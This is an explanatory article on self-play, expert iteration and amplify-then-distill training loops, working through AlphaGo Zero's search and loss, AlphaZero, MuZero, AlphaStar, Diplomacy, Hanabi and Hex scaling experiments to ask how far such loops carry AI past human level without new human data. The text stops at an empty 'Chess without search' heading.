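# Self-play and amplification loops that take AI past human level without new human data

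## What are these training loops, and why does human level matter to them?

Most AI systems learn much of what they can do from text that people wrote, games that people played, or answers that people marked as good or bad. Some training methods use the model's own results. The developer lets the model use extra computation on a problem, so that it produces better results than it would on a first try, then picks out the better results and trains the model on them. The improved model then repeats the cycle. The Go program AlphaGo Zero (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) surpassed the best human players this way without training on any human games. Researchers have since tried similar loops on language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly in mathematics and programming.

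Human level matters because many researchers expect a model that only copies people to end up roughly as good as the people it copies. A loop in which a model improves on its own output might take it past that level.

### Imitation and success

Such a system is built around a policy, the part of a model that gives a probability to each possible next move, token or action (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training shifts these probabilities towards a target that differs between methods.

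Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what people did. The developer shows the model a chess position or the start of a sentence and adjusts the model until its probabilities match the human continuation. The procedure doesn't measure whether that continuation was good. If most players blunder in a certain endgame, a model that makes the same blunder gets a good score.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. The model acts, it receives a score called the reward, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward can come from the rules of a game or from a program that runs the model's code, so a good move earns its reward even if no person has ever played it. The reward can also come from human raters, but in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect this to bring back a ceiling, because the model cannot find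 better strategies if the raters fail to appreciate them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the common view that there is no reason to believe a pure imitator would generalize beyond the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this claim in *Transcendence* (2024). Suppose that k experts contribute equally to the data and that expert i earns an average reward of Rᵢ. A model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the average of their behaviour, so it earns (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k. An average is never larger than its largest term, so the model cannot beat the best expert.

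The proof has a gap, which Zhang and colleagues exploit in the same paper by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how a model draws from its probabilities. At temperature 1 the model draws in proportion to them, while near 0 it almost always gives its most likely output. If the experts make different mistakes, the most likely move is often the one that most of them would have found, so a low temperature works like a majority vote. The team trained chess models on human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 with the temperature near 0. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the data.

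Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, had simulated experts write about a made-up world. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right and the errors were random, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The paper also describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. It can learn each topic mainly from the experts who write most about it, if they also know it best, and it can combine facts that no single expert had all of. All three methods need varied sources, and they only clean up or recombine what those sources supplied. It is therefore more accurate to say that imitation levels off near the level of its sources than at it.

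Yudkowsky objects to the whole framing in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that a language model is trained to predict text, which can be harder than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying, but predicting it requires factoring the product. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. This seems right about the objective, but it leaves open how far any real training run gets, as commenters on the essay pointed out. Yudkowsky himself does not expect the model to factor the product when the primes are large. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee better output. By his own analogy, an actress who knows exactly which errors a person would make will make those errors when she plays that person. Getting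 the better answer out of such a model requires some signal that ranks it above the typical one.

### The template

The loops share a structure, which Christiano (2017) described in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* using AlphaGo Zero as an example. The steps below follow that description but list selection separately.

1. Start with a model M that answers quickly, in one pass.
2. Build an amplified system A(M), which calls M many times: to search ahead, to make many attempts, to reason at greater length, or to divide the work among copies. Amplification means spending this extra computation to get better output than M gives in one pass.
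3. Select the better outputs of A(M).
4. Train a model of the same size to give those outputs in one pass. This is distillation. The result is the new M, and the cycle starts again.

The second round can improve on the first because A(M) contains M. A better M makes a better A(M), which sets a higher target for the next M. The process converges when the extra computation no longer changes the answer.

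Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration, a loop in which search improves on a network's choices and the network learns to imitate the search. They name two quantities that govern progress. The gap between the network alone, M, and the network with search, A(M), limits how much a round can gain, and the quality of the distillation determines how close the new M comes to that limit.

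Their experiments with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges, show both halves of a round. The search simulated 10,000 continuations for every move. A network trained to imitate it, but choosing moves without any search, won 87 of 162 games against it, so distillation caused no measurable loss of playing strength. The team then used a network of this kind to guide the search, and the guided version beat the unguided one in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but this hardly affects the comparison, because doubling the number of simulations without a network gave a win rate of only 56%.

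Two other families fill in the template differently. In self-play, the model supplies its own opponents or problems. In amplify-then-distill, a person breaks a question into parts, hands the parts to copies of the model, and combines the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls amplify-then-distill "iterated amplification".

| Loop | M | A(M) | What selects | What the new M learns |
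|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | A network that proposes moves or steps | A search over many continuations, guided by M | The results of the simulated continuations | To give the search's choice at once |
| Self-play | A model that plays both sides, or writes problems and solves them | Many games or attempts, often with search as well | The rules of the game, or some other check on the result | To do more of what won or passed |
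| Amplify-then-distill | A model that answers questions | A person, or a model of that person, working with several copies of M | No outside check; the person's judgement in splitting and combining | To give the combined answer in one pass |

The rows overlap. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, generates its games by self-play and improves its moves by search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero and expert iteration as the same kind of cycle. Amplify-then-distill differs more from the others because it has no external objective that defines a good answer.

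The selection step can use a verifier or a judge. A verifier is a procedure that reliably decides whether an output is correct, such as the rules of Go or a program that checks formal proofs. A judge is a learned or prompted model that scores outputs with no guarantee of being right. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes the same distinction and concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades where they cannot.

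### A worked example

If a language model solves a mathematics problem in 10% of its attempts, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is 0.9^16, or about 19%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 81%.

The model itself has not changed at this point, and someone who has 16 answers but cannot tell which one is right is not much better off than before. A perfect verifier discards the failures and keeps the success, and training on that success makes similar solutions more likely. If the one-attempt success rate rises to 20%, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%. In practice, the developer does this over thousands of problems, and the gain is worth having only if it carries over to problems outside the training set, because memorizing a solution does not make a model better at mathematics.

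This plain kind of loop can only select from what the model sometimes produces, so it matters how a 10% success rate is spread across problems. Researchers report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves every problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 81%. If a model instead always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, both scores are 10%, and the loop yields no new solutions to train on. Real models fall between these extremes.

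*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a recent version of the loop. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, a filter decides which to keep, and the developer trains the same model on those before the next round begins. In one of the paper's examples, a solution reaches the correct answer, 45, although one of its steps gives 9 × 5 as 50. A filter that compares only final answers keeps this solution, and the model then trains on the bad arithmetic. The paper's filter recomputes each step and rejects the solution.

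An imperfect judge can still be useful. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the original model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are correct. The judge accepts 90 correct solutions and 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted solutions are correct, compared with a tenth of the unfiltered ones. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) states the general condition that the accepted solutions must be better training data than the unfiltered ones. Mistakes that follow a pattern can be a bigger problem. If the judge accepts the same wrong argument in every round, training will make that argument more common.

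### Fixed scale, new human data and human level

Claims about these loops often sound stronger or weaker than they are because people use three terms loosely.

Fixed scale means that the network keeps the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Improving the model can still take a lot of computation, because each round includes all the searching or sampling in A(M) as well as the training. Anthony and colleagues report that their loop spent most of its running time generating moves by search. A less interesting way for a model to improve without growing is to copy a larger one. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) notes that a stronger teacher anywhere in the chain caps the apparent novelty at the teacher's level and makes it impossible to tell whether the loop itself produced the gain.

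"Without new human data" means that nobody adds human demonstrations, labels or ratings while the loop runs. The model may have learned from human data beforehand. AlphaGo Zero meets a strong form of this condition, since it began with random play. A language model trained on a large part of the internet can meet a much weaker form, even if it practises on problems with answer keys that people wrote earlier. Evidence about one form does not automatically apply to the other. Iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues designed it fails the condition. It trains a second model to predict a person's decisions and take over most of their work, but that model needs new examples from the person as training continues. In their experiments, a hand-written algorithm took the person's place.

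Human level means the performance of skilled people on a stated task. The task must be stated because a system can be above human level on one task and below it on another. A system can also surpass the people in its training data without passing human level. The chess models that reached a rating of 1500 outplayed everyone they had learned from, but Lichess has many stronger players. For example, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the models' ratings with a program that imitates players rated between 1900 and 2000.

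Some people want to hold AI at about human level for a time while researchers study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. A training loop that needs neither a larger network nor new human data could carry a system past human level even if model size and the supply of human data were limited. How well such limits would hold AI at that level therefore depends on whether these loops work outside games, and on how far they go before they stop improving the system.

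## How did AlphaGo Zero pass human players without human games?

Programs were learning by playing against themselves decades before AlphaGo Zero. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was one of them, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) lists it among the works that made board games a standard testing ground for machine learning. Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, played 1.5 million games of backgammon against itself and by 1993 was only slightly weaker than the best human players, according to the reference article *TD-Gammon*. AlphaGo Zero used search during training, so its network could learn from better moves than it would choose without search.

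### Expert iteration in Hex

Expert iteration is the general form of that loop. Anthony and colleagues wanted to use imitation on tasks that have no good expert at the start, so their loop has to build one. Their expert is a search guided by a network, which they call the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches from each one, and a new apprentice learns to reproduce what the expert found.

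A network can learn from either the move the expert chose or the share of the search that went to each move. The shares show when two moves were almost equally good. Anthony and colleagues tried both methods on the board game Hex. The two resulting networks were about equally good at predicting the search's chosen move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network that learned from shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Elo is a rating scale on which a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of games. AlphaGo Zero also learns from shares.

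The team then compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, an older method that adjusts a network according to the results of its games and uses no search. Both methods started from the same network, and expert iteration produced stronger players in less time. Even without search, later apprentices comfortably outperformed earlier experts. The network had therefore learned enough from one round of search for later rounds to build on.

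The finished program, trained by expert iteration starting with only the rules, played against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, helped by a hand-made procedure for proving that certain moves are inferior. The trained program won 75.3% of games when both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. The games used a 9×9 board, which is smaller than the usual tournament boards. The team could not obtain MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11×11 board. Anthony and colleagues therefore claim only that their program is competitive with the best Hex programs of that kind.

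### The network and the search in AlphaGo Zero

The AI company DeepMind developed the same loop independently and, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate, used about 100,000 times as much computation to train its program. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in the current position, the seven before it and whose turn it is. It has two outputs:

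- **p**, a list of probabilities for the 361 points on the board and for passing. This is the policy.
- **v**, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. A v of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are useless.

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For every move in the tree it stores the network's probability for that move (P), the number of visits so far, and the average value of the positions it has reached through that move (Q). The tree grows by one simulation at a time:

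1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position once, giving p and v. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the value instead.
3. The program adds one visit to every move along the path and updates each Q with the new value, counted from the side of the player who made the move.

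The score in the first step is

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

where "total visits" counts all visits to moves from the same position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate.

During training, the program runs 1,600 simulations for each move it plays, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It then converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π. Visit counts are more reliable than Q alone, because a high Q after one or two visits can be due to chance, while a move keeps getting visits only if its Q stays high. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program chooses each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, so that the games vary. After that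 it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so the search can try moves the network would otherwise rule out.

### A search by hand

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, but the positions that follow are worth 0.4 after A and 0.6 after B. In a real search these values would change as the tree grew. If they stay fixed and c = 1, the search goes as follows:

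| Total visits | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.761 | 0.726 |
| 32 | 16 | 16 | 0.666 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 34 | 66 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| 1,600 | 155 | 1,445 | 0.605 | 0.606 |

The network's high probability for A matters most at first. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and B's higher value matters more. After 100 visits, the square root of the total is 10, so A's score is 0.4 + 0.8 × 10/35, or about 0.629, and B's is 0.6 + 0.2 × 10/67, or about 0.630.

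The scores end up almost equal because the search always visits the move with the higher score, and each visit lowers that move's bonus. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows the scores converging this way during a search. It also notes that an idealized version of the search's output is the set of probabilities that makes the scores exactly equal.

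The search has reversed the network's ranking of the two moves. Training then shifts the network's probabilities from 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B towards 0.34 and 0.66, and the next search starts from the updated probabilities. If the network matched the new figures exactly, it would favour B before any search, and another search of 100 visits would end with about 11 visits to A and 89 to B.

### Why search improves the policy

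*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) says that a search improves the policy if the expected value of the move it selects is at least as high as that of a move drawn from the network's probabilities. In the example, drawing from the network's probabilities gives an expected value of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Drawing moves in proportion to their visits raises this to 0.34 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.6, or about 0.53, and always playing the most visited move raises it to 0.6.

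The search can improve on the network's own choice of move for two reasons. First, the network's two outputs can conflict. It may give a move a low probability but still rate the resulting position as good. Second, later positions can be easier to evaluate. A player who cannot tell at a glance whether a group of stones will survive may find it obvious six moves later, when the opponent has already captured the group. The search plays out those six moves, trying strong replies for both sides, and uses the evaluation of the later position to choose the current move. The network only has to evaluate some later positions more accurately than the present one.

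The visit counts also have a simple mathematical interpretation. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, prove that they approximate the solution of a separate problem, which is to choose the probabilities y that maximize

(average Q under y) − λ · (distance of y from the network's probabilities)

Here "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight λ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, so the search stays close to the network's suggestions at first and depends more on the values it has found as visits accumulate. In the worked example, λ falls from about 0.1 after 100 visits to 0.025 after 1,600, which raises B's share from 66% to 90%.

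A search is not guaranteed to improve on the network's own choice of move. Danihelka and colleagues give a counterexample for a related shortcut, which is to search only the moves the network rates most likely. Three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so choosing by those probabilities gives an average value of 0.2. A search that visits only the two most likely moves misses the good one and gets 0. AlphaZero's search can fail in a similar way when it does not visit every available move. Go has up to 362 of them, so the number of simulations matters a great deal. Danihelka and colleagues' replacement for the search helps most when there are few simulations, and they say the original works well when there are many, as with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 per move.

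### How the result of the game corrects the search

The search depends on the accuracy of the values it averages. If the true values in the example were reversed, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the search would still send 66 of its 100 visits to B. Choosing moves by the network's original probabilities would give an average value of 0.56, while choosing them in proportion to the visits would give about 0.47, so training on the visits would make the network worse. A loop that learned only from its own evaluations could repeat such a mistake indefinitely.

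AlphaGo Zero's training guards against this with a second target. When a self-play game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules of Go and labels every position in the game with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise. Silver and colleagues then adjust the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c′ · ‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the predicted value is from the actual result. The second measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's, and is smallest when p equals π. In the worked example, it falls from about 1.14 to 0.64 as the network's probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.34 and 0.66. The last term, scaled by a small constant c′, keeps the network's weights (θ) from growing large, which discourages the network from memorizing individual games.

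A single result is weak evidence about any one position, because a player can make an excellent move and lose the game much later. This noise averages out over many games. The value of v that minimizes the squared error is the mean result, so if players win 70% of the time from positions that the network treats alike, training moves v towards 0.4. Self-play also corrects overestimates that affect the program's choice of moves. If the network overrates the positions after B, the search plays B more often, more of those games end in defeat than v predicted, and training lowers v for such positions. Later searches find a lower Q for B and return to A.

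The rules of Go determine who won each game, not the network. The exception is when the program resigns a hopeless game to save computation, since that decision relies on its own estimate. To limit mistaken resignations, the team turned resignation off in 10% of games and played them to the end. It used these games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games were ones the program could have won.

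Researchers call this alternation policy iteration. It estimates how well the current player does, uses the estimates to find a better player, and repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, the search finds the better player, and the results of self-play provide the estimates. These estimates are true in a limited sense, since z records the results of games the program played against itself. The same position might turn out differently against another opponent, who could exploit a weakness that self-play never exposed.

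As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero had its latest network play 400 games against the best one so far every 1,000 training steps. If the latest network won more than 55% of those games, it took over generating the training games. This check turned out to be unnecessary, as Anthony and colleagues did without it in Hex and AlphaZero dropped it too.

### From random play to beating the champions

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights.

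| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 20 residual blocks | 40 residual blocks |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Simulations per move in self-play | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

A residual block is a group of layers, so the second network was about twice as deep. Each network stayed the same size throughout its run and improved through more games and more training. But the difference between the two runs reflects both a larger network and a much longer run.

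AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, the two programs played a match in which AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 chips spread over many machines. AlphaGo Zero also beat a stronger opponent, AlphaGo Master, 89–11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the same learning loop but had started by imitating human games, and it kept some hand-designed features from earlier versions. The result shows that the loop could reach a higher level without human games, but it does not establish that human games held Master back, because the programs differ in more than one respect.

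Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in an archive of human games. It chose the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the network from the first run, but the self-play program defeated the human-trained one within its first day of training. The archive consisted of amateur games, so the comparison probably understates what imitating the best professionals could do.

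AlphaGo Zero learned much of what people know about Go by playing itself. After three hours it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups live or die. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favour variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human player learns, only much later in training.

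How much of the final strength is in the network, and how much in the search? For the larger version, the team measured both in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played its most probable move. Its Elo rating was a little below that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and 2,130 points below that of the same network with search. If the Elo formula holds over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The program that passed the best human players was therefore the network combined with search, and these ratings do not place the network alone above those players.

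Distillation still improved the bare network a great deal. It went from random play to roughly the level of a program that could beat a professional, while choosing each move in a single pass. Matching the search is also hard because every improvement in the network improves the search that uses it. In the Hex experiment, a network did match a search, but that search had no network to guide it. The gap still matters for passing human level, because a system of this kind can be far above the best people when it has time to search and much closer to them when it does not.

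### Chess, shogi and learned rules

AlphaGo Zero used some properties specific to Go. For example, the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so the team could turn each training position into eight. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed such features to make AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). They used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

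In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Computer programs had surpassed people at chess long before, so this result compares AlphaZero with a superhuman program that relied on knowledge from strong human players. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network made up for the smaller search by focusing the search on more promising moves. In shogi (Japanese chess), AlphaZero won 91.2% of games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

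Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 specialized chips generating games in parallel. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one.

MuZero searches without using the game's rules to simulate moves. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict what the search needs, which is the next policy, the value and any immediate reward. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In one of these, Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to play well with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions, so the failure that Danihelka and colleagues describe does not always occur. The team also used Ms. Pac-Man to test what search contributes to learning.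 When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method that uses no search, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero still relies on the real game for the legal moves in the current position and for the actual results and scores that its network is trained to predict.

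## What did board games supply, and where did the loop level off?

AlphaZero's method carried over from Go to chess and shogi with few changes because the three games have a lot in common. Their rules supply four things that a training loop would otherwise have to get elsewhere:

1. An exact and fast simulator. A position inside the computer is the same as that position on a real board, so what a program learns there holds in a real game. Simulated games are also cheap. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, played about 1,000 games of Hex per second on each graphics processor.
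2. A result that nobody can dispute. The rules decide who won, so a move that only looks strong earns nothing.
3. Two players with opposed interests. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum.
4. An opponent at the learner's own level. AlphaZero always plays against its latest network, so both sides win some games and the results carry information about which moves were better. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had to manage without this when they trained a new network to beat a finished Go program. A network with random weights loses almost every game against such an opponent, so they started it against early versions of the program and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

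### Why opposed interests matter

Self-play measures how well a program does against itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this can in principle be enough to produce a program that no opponent can exploit.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose Anna and Ben are in equilibrium in a zero-sum game. Ben cannot gain by changing his strategy, and because Anna's result is the exact opposite of his, no change he makes can hurt her. Her strategy therefore guarantees her at least the equilibrium result against any opponent. If the players take turns going first, that result is an even score. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. It breaks even on average against everyone, including a player who always chooses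 rock, so it is safe but does not take advantage of weak opponents.

The argument fails with a third player, Carla. Ben might now switch to a strategy that hurts both himself and Anna while Carla gains, and the equilibrium does not protect Anna from that. Shared goals cause a different problem. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Either habit is an equilibrium, but someone who has learned one will collide with someone who has learned the other.

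Even with two opposed players, simple self-play may never reach a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that only learns to beat its latest version could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes a remedy called fictitious self-play, in which the program trains against an even mixture of all its earlier versions. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

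### StarCraft: when random play leads nowhere

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players run an economy and command armies in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played it one against one. The game has a simulator and a clear winner, but a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, a game takes thousands of steps, and each player sees only part of what the opponent is doing.

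Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why self-play struggles here. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it uses them badly. To discover that aircraft can be better, it would have to carry out a long and precise series of actions by chance. Go is easier to learn through self-play, since even two random players finish a game with a winner, and a slightly better player wins slightly more often.

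The team therefore trained AlphaStar to imitate human games first. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it penalized AlphaStar for departing from the imitated policy and, in some games, rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. To measure how much the human data helped, the team trained smaller test versions and rated them on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. The version with every use of human data scored 1,540, the version with none scored 149, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scored 418. These tests used a single map and limited training, so they don't rule out self-play from scratch in StarCraft.

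AlphaStar also trained against more varied opponents than AlphaZero did. Its league contained main agents, which played against themselves and past players, and exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league started with only imitation-trained agents (DeepMind, 2019) and produced almost 900 players over 44 days. In the team's comparisons, agents trained by plain self-play also reached a high rating, but they were more likely to lose the ability to beat their own earlier versions.

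Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and league training raised this to 99.8%. The loop could therefore improve a great deal on human play after starting from human games.

### Diplomacy: when there are more than two players

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and have to form temporary alliances to make progress. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players cannot send messages and must coordinate through their moves.

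In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy that keeps the map and the large number of possible moves, often more than 10²⁰ per turn. DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. The large number of moves therefore did not by itself make self-play fail.

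They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it against programs that had learned from human games, including SearchBot, but not against people. They also applied a version of their method to networks that had first learned from human games, which produced the agent listed in the table as human-started. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

| One copy of | Playing with six copies of | Average score |
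|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA is very strong among copies of itself but below average among players with human habits. Even two DORAs from separate training runs do badly when they play together. Bakhtin and colleagues say this happens because Diplomacy rewards coordination. When two players jointly attack a third, one player's unit attacks and the other's supports it, and the two orders must match exactly. Either player could take either role, but a player who expects the wrong arrangement wastes the turn. Each training run can settle on different arrangements, which may all differ from the ones people use.

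The human-started agent did well against SearchBot because it began close to human play and improved from there. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a related remedy that penalizes the program's search for straying from a policy that imitates people. The resulting program is much stronger than pure imitation and predicts human moves at least as well.

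Games with more than two players do not always cause this trouble. Bakhtin and colleagues point to six-player poker, where self-play produced a superhuman program even though no theorem guaranteed it would. This may be because poker players gain less from coordinating with each other.

### Hanabi: when the players share a goal

Hanabi is a cooperative card game, scored out of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a convention that self-play can produce, in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. This convention helps two copies of the same program play together, but it misleads any other partner.

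*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that one strong self-play agent scored 23.99 when paired with itself but 20.99 when paired with agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The paper proposes Other-Play, a training method that discourages conventions based on arbitrary labels, such as which colour is which. An agent trained this way averaged 15.75 with people who knew the game but were not experts.

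Other-Play does not remove the problem. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with a program that imitates people. The paper's own method, which builds up conventions step by step from a player that uses none, made the gap between the first two scores much smaller. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) found that in games of three to five players, Other-Play and another established method still did well with copies and poorly with unfamiliar partners. Its own agents scored slightly lower with copies but more consistently with unfamiliar partners.

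In both Hanabi and Diplomacy, self-play trained agents to get good results when playing with copies of themselves, and they did. Playing well with people is a different task, and the rules of a game contain no information about how people play it.

### How far a network of fixed size can go

Network size can limit the loop even in Go, chess and Hex, which meet the conditions for self-play. Jones measured this by training about 200 AlphaZero agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and had each pair from the same board size play 1,024 games, for a total of about 700 million.

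Hex allows an absolute measure of strength. On boards of up to 9×9, the program MoHex can play perfectly if it has enough time, so Jones set perfect play to an Elo rating of 0 and rated weaker play below it. The best agents matched MoHex, and the fastest to do so on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on a single graphics card.

Each network started at random play, improved quickly, and then levelled off at a strength that depended on its size. Further training then helped little, while a larger network could keep improving. Jones then took the best agent at each level of training computation, whatever its size. Among these agents, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, until play was perfect. An agent trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games.

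More search during play could replace some of the training. With ten times as much training computation, an agent could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search, examining about four positions per move instead of 64. This substitution reaches its limit when the agent examines only one position, because the network is then playing without search. But the comparison uses the best agents of any size, so some of the extra training computation may have gone into larger networks. It does not show that a network of fixed size could make up for the loss of any amount of search through more training.

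These experiments used small boards and a game with simple rules. Neumann and Gros studied Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) and found a similar relation between strength and computation, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Neumann and Gros also examined the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which have long tails with very little improvement. If the relation from the smaller games held for these systems, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached a higher rating in the same training time. Neumann and Gros leave open whether it does, since Go, chess and shogi are much larger games.

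### Chess without search

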